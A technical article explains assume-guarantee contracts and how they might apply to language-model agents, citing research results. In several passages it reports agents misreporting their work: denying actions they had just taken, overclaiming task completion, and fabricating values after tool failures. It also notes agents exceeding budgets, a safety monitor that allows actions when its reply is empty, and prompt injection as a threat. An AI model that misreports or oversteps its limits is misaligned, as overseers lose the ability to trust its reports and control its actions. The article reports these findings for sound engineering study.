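# Assume-guarantee contracts for language-model agent components

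## How assume-guarantee contracts work

An assume-guarantee contract is a two-part specification for one component of a larger system. The assumption describes how the component's surroundings must behave, and the guarantee describes how the component will behave as long as they do. A voltage regulator, for example, might guarantee an output of five volts on the assumption that its input stays between seven and twelve. Engineers use such contracts to work out the properties of a whole system from the specifications of its parts, without studying the inside of every part at once. The idea comes from research on proving programs correct, mostly from the late 1960s to the 1980s, and designers of cars, aircraft and industrial machinery have since adopted it.

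A component is any part with its own inputs and outputs, and its environment is everything it interacts with, including other components. Software developers have recently started to build systems whose components are language-model agents. Each agent consists of a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it), its instructions, and tools such as a file editor or a payment interface. Contracts suit these systems because one agent's output is often another agent's input. But no programmer wrote the model's behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether such a component can meet a contract at all. Much of the disagreement concerns two questions that the theory answers exactly for ordinary programs: what happens when an assumption fails, and whether the guarantees of separate agents combine into a guarantee for the system.

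### Preconditions and postconditions

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, following earlier ideas of Robert Floyd, proposed a notation in which a piece of program stands between two statements:

{P} c {Q}

In the triple {P} c {Q}, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P holds when the command c starts, and c finishes, then Q holds at the end. For example, the triple for withdrawing an amount a from a bank account could be {balance ≥ a} balance := balance − a {balance ≥ 0}. If the precondition is false, as it is when the withdrawal is larger than the balance, the triple is true whatever the command does.

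Triples can be chained: if {P} c {Q} and {Q} d {R} hold, then {P} c; d {R} also holds, because the postcondition of c is the precondition of d. The postcondition of c is said to discharge the precondition of d. Discharging an assumption or a guarantee means showing that it holds, whether by proof, test or enforcement.

Bertrand Meyer turned the logic into a practical method for programmers, which he called design by contract. Each routine in a program has a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the routine must meet in return. A caller who asks for the square root of −4 has broken the precondition, so the routine no longer has to meet its postcondition. If the routine returns 3 as the square root of 4, the fault lies with whoever wrote the routine. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) point out in *Contracts for System Design* that this style fits sequential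 programs, where one command follows another. While a command runs, nothing changes except what the command itself changes.

### Rely and guarantee

That condition fails when two processes run at the same time on shared data. One process may check that the balance is 100 and then withdraw 80, and another may withdraw 50 between those two steps. Each process is correct by itself, but together they overdraw the account.

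An early method by Susan Owicki and David Gries dealt with this by proving each process separately, then checking that no step of one process invalidates the proof of another. In his 2016 lecture slides, *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, Cliff Jones objects that this check comes entirely after the fact and that the method is not compositional. A team that has finished its own process cannot know that it is correct until the other teams have finished theirs.

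Jones put interference into the specification, first in the monograph *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981). Two years later, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* extended the older development methods to programs that interfere through shared storage or messages. In this approach, a specification has four conditions. The precondition and the rely condition are assumptions, and the guarantee condition and the postcondition are commitments. The precondition applies only at the start. The rely condition relates the states before and after every step that the environment takes while the process is running. The guarantee condition is a relation of the same form on the process's own steps.

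For example, two agents might edit the same software repository. One repairs the parser, the part of the program that reads input files, and the other revises the manual.

| Condition | Parser agent | Manual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The program compiles | The manual's source files are complete |
| Rely | Nobody else changes a file in the parser folder | Nobody else changes a file in the manual folder |
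| Guarantee | Every edit stays inside the parser folder | Every edit stays inside the manual folder |
| Postcondition | The parser's tests pass | Every link within the manual works |

When the two agents run together, each must tolerate every step the other's guarantee permits. If r₁ and g₁ are the sets of steps permitted by the parser agent's rely and guarantee conditions, and r₂ and g₂ are the corresponding sets for the manual agent, the rule requires g₁ ⊆ r₂ and g₂ ⊆ r₁. Both inclusions hold here because an edit inside the parser folder does not change the manual folder, and vice versa. Each agent must also tolerate the steps of any other programs working in the repository. The pair guarantees g₁ ∪ g₂, because every step it takes is a step of one agent or the other.

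Now suppose the manual must also list the parser's functions by their correct names. The manual agent then needs a stronger rely condition: nobody else renames a function in the parser folder. The parser agent's guarantee permits any edit inside that folder, so the inclusion g₁ ⊆ r₂ fails. The designer can have the parser agent guarantee that it won't rename functions, or accept a manual that matches the names as they were when the manual agent read them. Comparing the two specifications reveals the conflict before either agent reads or edits a file.

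Separate folders are the simplest case. Two agents can also share a log file if each guarantees that it will only add lines at the end and relies on the other to do the same. The lines an agent has already read then stay unchanged, however many are added later. In general, the facts an agent reasons from must remain true after every step that its rely condition permits.

The method can complicate both specifications and proofs, as the lecture slides *Concurrent Separation Logic* show with a sorting program that splits a list between two parallel copies of itself. Under rely-guarantee, each copy must rely on nothing else touching its segment and guarantee to touch only that segment. Separation logic, a later system, has a connective for stating that two pieces of memory do not overlap, so a plain precondition and postcondition are enough. The same simplification is available for agents that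 work in separate folders, but not for agents that write to the same file.

### The contract as a pair of sets

Jones's conditions are about programs and their states. Car and aircraft manufacturers wanted a theory that also covered timing, power consumption and physical motion, and that worked across companies, since carmakers buy whole subsystems from suppliers. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) gave such a theory, and later work has mostly kept its definitions.

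A behaviour is one complete history of the values on every input and output. A component M is the set of behaviours it can show. A property is also a set of behaviours, those that meet some criterion. Connecting two components means intersecting their sets, because both components must allow every behaviour of the joined system. A contract is a pair of properties (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee.

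A component M implements the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

that is, if every behaviour of M that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. Equivalently, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A: each behaviour of M lies in G or outside A. A valid environment for the contract is a component E with E ⊆ A.

Take a component that reads a customer's order and passes on an amount for the refund. Let x be the amount of the order and y the amount passed on. The contract assumes 0 ≤ x ≤ 500 and guarantees 0 ≤ y ≤ x. A component that turns an order of 200 into y = 180 is within the contract, and one that turns it into 250 is not. If the order is for 900, any y at all is within the contract. (A guarantee that holds only because its assumption has failed is vacuous, and of no use to the customer.)

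A contract is consistent if it has at least one implementation and compatible if it has at least one valid environment. A contract that assumes nothing and guarantees that y is both above and below 100 is inconsistent. One that assumes an order amount both above 500 and below 100 is incompatible, because no customer could supply it. The consistency test is lenient when contracts are defined only as sets of behaviours. If the impossible guarantee comes with the assumption that the input x satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ 500, a component whose behaviours all have x outside that range counts as an implementation. No real component can choose its inputs this way, so Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone refine the theory by distinguishing the ports a component controls from those it does not.

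Different pairs can describe the same contract, because what G contains outside A doesn't affect the implementations. To get a single representative, the theory replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, the largest guarantee with the same implementations. This step, called saturation, changes neither the implementations nor the valid environments, but comparisons between contracts go wrong without it.

The comparison that matters most is refinement. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, which for saturated contracts means

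A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

A more robust extraction component accepts every x and returns 0 if x is below 0, 500 if x is above 500, and x otherwise. It is a fit replacement for the component above because it does what the old contract required for every order from 0 to 500 and returns something sensible for other inputs. But for x = −5 it returns y = 0, and the pair (−5, 0) does not satisfy 0 ≤ y ≤ x, so the component fails the unsaturated guarantee. After saturation, G includes (−5, 0) because −5 lies outside the assumption, and the refinement holds.

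Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, put these definitions into Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Among other things, they proved that the test on sets matches the intended meaning of refinement, which is that every implementation of the refined contract implements the original and every valid environment of the original is valid for the refined contract.

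A component may also have several contracts, often from different engineering teams. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone describe a control unit that a monitoring unit supervises. One contract assumes that the control unit has no fault and guarantees the normal output. Another assumes that the monitoring unit has no fault and guarantees that a dangerous output never occurs. The conjunction of the two, (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂) for saturated contracts, assumes only that at least one of the units works. It guarantees the normal output whenever the control unit works and rules out the dangerous output whenever the monitoring unit works. A contract can thus cover how a component behaves under a fault, but only if someone has specified that fault.

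### Composition, with an order and a refund

Composition derives a system's contract from the contracts of its parts. Defining the composite of two contracts is not straightforward, because each component is part of the other's environment. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) give three requirements for the composite contract, following a principle they trace to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. First, connecting any implementation of contract 1 to any implementation of contract 2 must produce an implementation of the composite. Second, any valid environment of the composite, together with any implementation of contract 1, must be a valid environment for contract 2. Third, the same must hold with contracts 1 and 2 swapped. The composition is the smallest contract, in the order of refinement, that meets all three requirements.

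For saturated contracts the composite guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂. The composite assumption A has to satisfy A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂, and the largest such set is (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂) ∩ (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁). In a saturated contract everything outside the guarantee lies inside the assumption, and with that the expression simplifies to

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

The environment must satisfy both components' assumptions, except in behaviours where one of the components has broken its own contract. Implementations of the contracts never show such behaviours, so the exception is harmless. It means the environment doesn't have to provide what the components already guarantee each other.

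Suppose the extraction agent is connected to a refund agent, which receives y and pays out z. Under the contract above, the extraction agent assumes 0 ≤ x ≤ 500 and guarantees 0 ≤ y ≤ x. The refund agent assumes 0 ≤ y ≤ 500 and guarantees z ≤ y. A behaviour is a triple (x, y, z), and the aim is a contract for the pair that mentions only x and z, since the customer never sees y.

Saturating the two guarantees gives

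G₁: 0 ≤ y ≤ x, or x lies outside 0–500

G₂: z ≤ y, or y lies outside 0–500

The composite guarantee requires both G₁ and G₂ to hold. If x is between 0 and 500, then G₁ requires y to be between 0 and x, so y is at most 500. The exception in G₂ therefore does not apply, so z ≤ y, which gives z ≤ y ≤ x.

The composite assumption A contains a triple if x and y both lie in 0–500, or if either agent has broken its contract. If x is in that range, then either y lies between 0 and x and both agents' assumptions hold, or it does not and the extraction agent has broken its contract. A therefore contains every triple with x in range. The only other triples in A are those with y in range and z above y, where the refund agent has broken its contract.

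It remains to remove y. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone do this by requiring the assumption for every value of the hidden variable and the guarantee for at least one. If x is outside 0–500, the value y = 600 gives a triple that A does not admit: neither agent has broken its contract, and neither assumption holds. So the assumption comes down to 0 ≤ x ≤ 500. As for the guarantee, when x is in range there is a y with 0 ≤ y ≤ x and z ≤ y exactly when z ≤ x (take y = x). The system contract is

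assume 0 ≤ x ≤ 500, guarantee z ≤ x

The refund agent's assumption about y has disappeared. The extraction agent discharges it, and nobody outside the system needs to know that it exists.

In practice, there is no need to go through all the sets. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that computes compositions and includes a theorem that gives the answer quickly. The first step is to find a condition that, together with what the extraction agent assumes and guarantees, implies the refund agent's assumption. Here no extra condition is needed, because 0 ≤ x ≤ 500 and 0 ≤ y ≤ x already imply 0 ≤ y ≤ 500. The second step is to find a consequence of the two guarantees that does not mention y, such as z ≤ x. The theorem ensures that the system satisfies the resulting contract, though in general this contract may be looser than the exact composition.

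Suppose the extraction agent accepts orders up to 1,000 and everything else stays the same. The two agents no longer fit together, because an order of 800 may produce y = 700, which the refund agent was not meant to handle. The same calculation gives the same system contract, which assumes 0 ≤ x ≤ 500. The system cannot use the extraction agent's wider range, and whoever assembles it can see this from the contract before an order of 800 arrives.

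The system contract also leaves much unspecified. A refund of zero on every order satisfies it. So does a refund of −40, which is a charge, because the refund agent's guarantee has no lower bound. The algebra preserves the written conditions but does not add missing ones.

Composition can also be reversed. Given the system contract and the extraction agent's contract, an operation called the quotient yields the loosest contract for the missing part. Here, that part may assume 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 500 and need only guarantee z ≤ x. This guarantee is weaker than z ≤ y, so a refund agent that can see the original order could pay back more than the extracted amount without violating the system contract.

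### Circular reasoning

In the refund example, information flows one way. But agents often work in loops, where a planner and a coder depend on each other and each one's guarantee is the other's assumption. Cancelling the two assumptions against each other is not, in general, a sound way to establish both guarantees, as Abadi and Plotkin (1993) point out in *A Logical View of Composition*. They call the reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular". Each guarantee would rest on the other, so perhaps neither holds.

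The inference is still sometimes valid. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published a rule of this kind in 1981 for the safety properties of processes that exchange messages. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport call it the first such theorem they know of and give two examples that show the difference between valid and invalid inferences.

Suppose process C controls variable c, process D controls variable d, and both variables start at 0. C repeatedly copies d into c, and D repeatedly copies c into d. In one pair of contracts, C guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and D guarantees the converse. Both variables do stay at 0 forever, so the circular reasoning reaches a correct conclusion. In a second pair, C guarantees that c will eventually equal 1, assuming that d eventually will, and D guarantees the converse. The same processes satisfy these contracts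 too, since if either variable ever became 1, the other process would copy it. But neither guarantee comes true, because nothing ever sets either variable to 1.

"Always 0" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite instant, and the trace (the recorded sequence of events) up to that instant is enough to prove it. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some time. No unfinished trace can refute a liveness property, because the good event may still happen.

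The argument for safety shows that there can be no first violation. C's contract means that if d has been 0 up to step n, then c is 0 up to step n + 1. D's contract is the same with c and d swapped. Suppose a variable first leaves 0 at step n + 1. Both variables were 0 up to step n, so both assumptions held up to then. Both guarantees therefore hold up to step n + 1, which contradicts the supposition. Since there is no first violation, there is no violation at all. This argument doesn't work for liveness, because liveness violations, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", do not happen at any particular instant.

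Two agents can easily end up waiting for each other forever without either breaking its contract. For example, a reviewer may agree to comment once the author has revised the draft, while the author agrees to revise once the reviewer has commented. Each contract requires the agent to act eventually only if the other eventually acts, so neither has to go first.

Abadi and Lamport require a component's guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption about the environment. The extra step is essential because a plain implication requires the guarantee only if the assumption holds throughout. As they explain, a system could then break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if the environment broke the assumption later. The stricter form rules out no component that one could actually build, because a component cannot foresee that its environment will misbehave.

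The set formula of the previous subsection uses plain implication, which does not support the circular inference even for safety. For example, let C's contract be the pair ("d always 0", "c always 0") and D's the reverse, with both saturated. The intersection of the guarantees contains the behaviours in which both variables are always 0 and those in which neither is always 0. The composite assumption excludes exactly the second group, so the original problem remains, but now in the assumption. The formula treats "eventually 1" the same way because it ignores the order of events. Incer, Badithela and colleagues designed Pacti to reject the composition of two contracts when each component drives the other's inputs and the assumptions depend on those inputs.

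Even under the stricter reading, the theorem for safety properties holds only under certain conditions. Abadi and Lamport (1993) had already found in *Composing Specifications* that whether composition is valid depends on the precise nature of the properties. Their 1995 paper gives the example of two queues in series, each with room for N items, which together should behave like one queue with room for 2N + 1. In the usual style of specification, where only one component acts at a time, the proof works only with the added condition that no two components change their outputs at the same instant, which is not part of the separate specifications. Designers of agent systems that run in parallel would have to state this condition or do without it.

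For liveness, one option is to avoid the circular dependency by having some component act without waiting. Another is to use a rule with stronger premises, and Yih-Kuen Tsay gives composition rules that allow liveness properties in assumptions. In practice, Abadi and Lamport recommend limiting the environment assumption to safety properties.

A deadline is often a simpler solution. "The reviewer comments within an hour" is a safety property, because a one-hour trace can refute it. Suppose the author and reviewer each promise to act within the hour, assuming that the other does. Just before the hour is up, neither assumption has failed, so under the stricter reading both must have acted when the hour ends. An agent that only waits for the other therefore breaches its contract. The deadline doesn't make such an agent more useful, but it lets a test detect the breach.

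### What engineers gain, and how they discharge a contract

Industry became interested in contracts because of problems integrating components. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues cite a 2008 market survey in which 63.0% of system integration, test and verification tasks ran late in the automotive industry, and 66.7% in medical devices. Many such delays happen because one team made an assumption and never told the other.

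Contracts let teams work separately. A company splits a system contract C into C₁ and C₂, checks once that their composition refines C, builds one part itself and orders the other from a supplier. If both parts implement their contracts, the whole system meets C, and the company doesn't need to see the supplier's design. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014) state the general theorem in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*. If two compatible contracts are each replaced by a refinement, the new contracts are also compatible, and their composition refines the old composition. The same theorem lets a team later replace the extraction agent with the more robust version that limits x to the range 0 to 500. The system contract still holds, and the team doesn't need to recheck the refund agent.

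Contracts also determine who is at fault for a breach. The extraction agent is at fault if a trace shows x = 200 and y = 250, and the refund agent is at fault if it shows y = 150 and z = 180. If x = 900, whoever let that order into the system broke the extraction agent's assumption, so the agent's maker is not at fault, whatever the value of y. The refund agent's contract mentions only y and z, so it still applies as long as y is between 0 and 500. Even when x = 900, a payment of 400 on y = 300 would breach it.

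Assume-guarantee contracts may not always be worth the effort. Abadi and Lamport admitted in 1995 that they had applied their composition theorem "only to toy examples". They added that a general contract is unnecessary when a component will be used only in one known system. Lamport's *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* has a section headed "Why Bother?". The case for contracts is strongest when the system is too large to verify as a whole, or when different people build the parts and want to replace them later.

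Someone has to check that M ∩ A ⊆ G holds for each actual component, because the algebra does not show that a component implements its contract. For written code, there are three ways to do this, and they differ in what they establish.

A proof works from the program text. Suppose the refund agent is an ordinary function that pays nine tenths of the extracted amount, z = 0.9y. Then z ≤ y holds exactly when y ≥ 0. The contract assumes that y is at least 0, so the guarantee holds for every permitted input, including untested ones. The proof also shows that the guarantee depends on this lower limit, because at y = −100 the function would return −90, which is more than y. The guarantee does not depend on the upper limit of 500.

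A complete proof of this kind may be infeasible for larger programs, and when the data range over infinite sets, there is often no procedure that always decides the question. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger describe abstraction as one way around this. The engineer replaces the program with a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and perhaps more, then proves the property of the model. Any extra behaviours can cause false alarms. For example, a model that records only ranges would include that y lies between 0 and 500 and z between 0 and 450, but not the connection between them. Checking this model would show that z might exceed y, although it never does in the program.

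A test runs the program and checks the result. One failure disproves the guarantee, but successes usually don't prove it unless the tests cover every possible input. If y is in whole dollars, there are 501 permitted values, and trying them all verifies the function, provided that the same input always gives the same output and nothing else affects it. A computer can also easily try all 50,001 values in cents. If the input is a customer's letter, there are too many possible letters to test.

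Enforcement adds checks around the component. A few lines of code before the refund function can reject any y outside 0–500, and a few lines after it can block any payment where z is above y. The first check stops every violation of the assumption and the second stops every violation of the guarantee, but a blocked payment leaves a customer without a refund, and somebody has to decide what happens next. Proof and exhaustive testing require a program whose code and inputs determine its behavior, whereas the check on z works the same way however z was produced.

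## What a language-model component could assume and guarantee

In the refund example, anyone could read the values of x, y and z from the running system. A language-model agent's inputs are letters, web pages and database records, and its outputs are prose and tool calls. To write a contract for one, an engineer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, then find testable conditions for each side.

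### Where the component ends

The program around a model, which developers call the harness, assembles the text the model receives, carries out the tool calls it writes, and ends the run. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. A contract could cover the model alone, the model with its prompt and tools, or all of these together with a monitor, a program outside the model that checks the agent's actions and can block them. Whether a clause is true can depend on which of these the contract covers.

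Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested the clause "no answer advises the reader to buy or sell a share" on an agent that writes briefings about Korean companies. When the rule was only in the prompt, the agent gave such advice in all 15 runs in which the question invited it. When code checked each answer and replaced any bad one with an answer built from a template, no such advice reached the reader. In those runs, the component satisfied the clause only when it included the checker.

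The harness affects a model's results even without a checker. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank. One model handled 93.6% of the cases correctly, the best result of the four models, when a second copy of it reviewed each action. It handled 82.1% correctly, the worst of the four, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. Another model's results varied by only 1.9 points across harnesses, although the difference in harness effects between models was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also reports that the direction of the effect depends on the model. A test of a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence that it meets a contract in another.

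The component's boundary is usually best drawn around the model, its prompt and its permission to call certain tools. The tool calls are then the component's outputs, and their results come from the environment. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) make the same distinction in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, separating conditions that the agent's actions determine from those that its environment determines. A monitor can have its own contract.

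### What the agent could assume

The simplest assumptions concern the type, format and length of the input, and a few lines of code can check them before the model runs. A length limit well below the model's maximum can be useful. When Huyut added eighty harmless entries of customer history (about 2,400 words) to the prompt, the share of cases with a rule violation rose from 9.6% to 11.1%.

An agent may also assume that the caller has certain permissions, or that a message comes from the person named as its sender. The model can't verify either from the text alone, because anyone can type "I am the account holder". The harness can verify them if it has login records and labels each piece of text with its source.

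Agents depend heavily on the assumption that tool results are true. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the tool results that 14 models received. A plausible false answer in the search results ended up in the agent's final answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 40.1% for false claims in another agent's summary of a document and 35.5% for wrong numbers from a program that the agent had run. On questions that the models could answer correctly without searching, the false answer still ended up in the final answer 56.4% of the time.

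The designer also cannot count on the agent to notice that the assumption has failed. In Kraishan (2026), *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated a tool failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

A better assumption is that a tool returns either the current value or an explicit error. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state for the agent to report cut this rate by a factor of about ten, and gave developers a fixed marker they can find with a simple text search. *Contract2Tool* (2026) describes a method for generating the tools' side of the agreement,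 a contract for each tool that lists its preconditions, effects and risk.

It's harder to state the assumption that a request resembles those the developers tested. The voltage regulator had a range of seven to twelve volts, but requests in ordinary language have no such scale. One of Huyut's rules lets customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the test cases include agreements signed 13, 14 and 15 days earlier. The three requests are worded almost identically, but they don't all have the same correct response.

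Finally, an agent may assume that nothing it reads contains hostile instructions. Attackers have a reason to violate this assumption, unlike the others.

### What the agent could guarantee

Some guarantees cover the form of a component's output and its use of tools. For example, a component might guarantee that its reply has certain fields, that it calls only certain tools, or that it checks a customer's identity before disclosing a balance. Similar clauses were in use before agents. *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) sorted the contracts of machine-learning libraries into conditions on a single call, conditions on the order of calls, and mixtures of the two.

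How firmly such a clause holds depends on what enforces it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, distinguish three levels of enforcement. With a prompt-only rule, the program states the rule to the model but never checks that the reply follows it. With a code-checked rule, the program tests the reply and rejects or repairs it if it breaks the rule. With a capability-bound rule, the agent has no means of breaking the rule, for instance because it was never given the tool it would need to do so.

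Weng and colleagues examined 496 model calls in the code of 40 open-source agent systems. For each one, an AI agent that never saw the code listed the conditions the call should meet, and human reviewers checked the list. Of these calls, 82% had checks both before and after, but only 5.3% met every condition listed for them. The checks mostly covered form. STORM, a research assistant, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval.

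A clause can be easy to check and still hard for the model to meet. In four of Huyut's five harnesses, the agents almost never took steps in the wrong order. But they got only about two thirds of the credit withdrawal cases right, largely because they miscounted days. Having the same model review each action didn't help here, presumably because the reviewer miscounted too. An ordinary program can count days without error, so the designer should implement that clause in code.

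Other guarantees limit which data may go where. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 164 of those 921 they lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. A program can find a diagnosis that the agent copies into a message, but somebody has to judge whether a paraphrase reveals it.

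Checking faithfulness to a source always requires a judge. A summary is faithful if the source supports every sentence in it, but both people and models make mistakes in applying this rule. People apparently accept summaries that are mostly right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared people's overall verdicts on summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five models. On two of four collections, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they matched the strict rule, whichever model supplied the sentence verdicts. On the other two, they did so for three of the five models.

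The most accurate of the five models disagreed with a human annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of sentences, depending on the collection. If a judge wrongly rejected one supported sentence in ten, independently each time, it would pass a fully supported five-sentence summary about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

The broadest guarantee is that the agent does what the user intended. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this guarantee precise. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations have that name. The request presupposes that only one reservation fits. Under the paper's standard, the agent may act on a presupposition if it has seen that the presupposition is true, if the user has settled the matter when asked, or if it tells the user while the action can still be undone.

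Whether an agent can meet this standard depends on the search tool. On 16 tasks of this kind, 36 older agents acted in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, in 54% when it showed one record and a count of two, and in 79% when it showed only the first match. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted when the search listed or counted both records, but acted in at least 93% of runs when it showed only the first. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, any agent is equally likely in both cases to act before it asks a question. An added check changes both probabilities by the same amount, so more caution would not have helped the agents distinguish the two cases. The guarantee therefore needs the assumption about the environment that the search lists or at least counts all matches.

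| Clause | Side | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Type, format and length of the input | Assumption | A program |
| Caller's permissions | Assumption | A program with access records |
| Origin of each text | Assumption | A program, if the harness labels the sources |
| Tool results are current | Assumption | A program, if results carry a date or version number |
| Tool results are true | Assumption | A judge |
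| No hostile instructions | Assumption | A judge |
| Request falls in a tested domain | Assumption | No agreed test |
| Output format, permitted tools, order of calls | Guarantee | A program |
| Numeric limits | Guarantee | A program with access to the figures |
| Data reach only permitted recipients | Guarantee | A program for copied data, a judge for paraphrases |
| Spending | Guarantee | A program, after each model call |
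| Faithfulness to a source | Guarantee | A judge |
| Serving the user's intent | Guarantee | No agreed test, though the user can settle particular points |

A program that checks guarantees should read the trace of the agent's actions, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In 26% of the violations Huyut found, the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just taken. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that agents claimed to have completed their tasks 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official evaluators confirmed they had.

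### A contract around each model call

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) applies Meyer's design by contract to every call to a model. The paper defines an agent as a tuple ⟨M, Π, Θ, T, C⟩ of models, instructions, settings such as the number of retries, the data types the agent can handle, and contracts. The programmer defines each type as a set of fields with structural requirements and written descriptions, which also guide the model. Preconditions and postconditions are functions that return "true" or raise an error with an explanation.

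On each call, the layer checks the type of the input and then the precondition. The model generates an output of the required type, and the layer checks the postcondition. If a check fails and the programmer has switched on repair, the layer sends the model the explanation, along with the errors from earlier attempts so that the model doesn't repeat them, and tries again.

Repair applies to inputs as well, which departs from Meyer's rule that a broken precondition is the caller's fault. The model may fill in a missing field, for example with a default value or an email address it extracts from the text. The input then passes the check even if the address belongs to the wrong customer.

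The programmer's own function runs at the end whether or not the checks have passed, and it can keep the system running by returning a safe default of the right type. But the next component may then receive a default in place of a verified result, and it needs a signal showing which one it has. Ahn and Kim's harness records every such substitution in its trace. Without a record, a fallback can make a failure look like a success. Weng and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a policy. The code returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or unreadable.

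Leoveanu-Condrei's scheme allows any condition that a programmer can write as a function on typed data. It treats the success of each call as random and estimates the probability of success from recent calls. The proposal includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often repair works.

### Contracts for resources

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, are mainly concerned with spending. They cite a system in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts, (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ): the permitted inputs, the required outputs, the skills the agent may use, resource limits, a time limit, success criteria and the conditions that end the run. The resource limits could be 100,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), ten web searches and five dollars, and the run ends when any one is used up. In assume-guarantee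 terms, the permitted inputs (I) are an assumption, and most of the other parts belong to the guarantee.

The success criteria fit the earlier theory less well. Each criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7, an agent can miss one of the two lighter criteria and still fulfil the contract, so a component that receives its output can't rely on either being met.

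An agent with budget B can give its helpers budgets b₁, …, bₙ only if b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B for every resource. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in reserve and give 30,000 to each of three helpers. If one helper finishes after using 20,000, its remaining 10,000 return to a shared pool. Together, the individual limits cap total use, regardless of what the agents write.

The number of tokens a model call will use is unknown until the call ends, so the contract can block the next call but can't stop the one that crosses the limit. In a test with three agents and 50 research topics, Ye and Tan counted no violations of the conservation rule, yet one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the program halted it. This didn't count as a violation because the program enforces the rule when it allocates budgets, and the agent exceeded its budget afterwards. To keep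 actual use within the limit, the program would have to cap the length of every call and start a call only if its maximum token use fits within the remaining budget.

On 70 programming problems, a contract with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of solved problems fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The agents without a contract had up to six rounds and no information about a budget, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of allowing fewer rounds or using a different prompt.

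### Whether one contract makes two agents equivalent

Leoveanu-Condrei claims that agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts, and differ only in their probability of success, their costs and their capacity to meet more complex conditions.

Both agents satisfy M ∩ A ⊆ G, but that doesn't determine how they compare within G. For instance, the extraction agent in the refund example must turn an order x into an amount y with 0 ≤ y ≤ x. A version that always returns y = x and one that always returns y = 0 both meet the contract every time, and they could cost the same to run, but the first gives customers a full refund and the second gives them nothing.

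Real agents differ in this way too. Ahn and Kim put three models into the same harness for 270 runs, and every run passed the checks that the code enforced. On the full set of checks, which also covered what the models composed, the pass rates were 65.6%, 68.9% and 85.6%. The models therefore differed only on the clauses that the code did not enforce.

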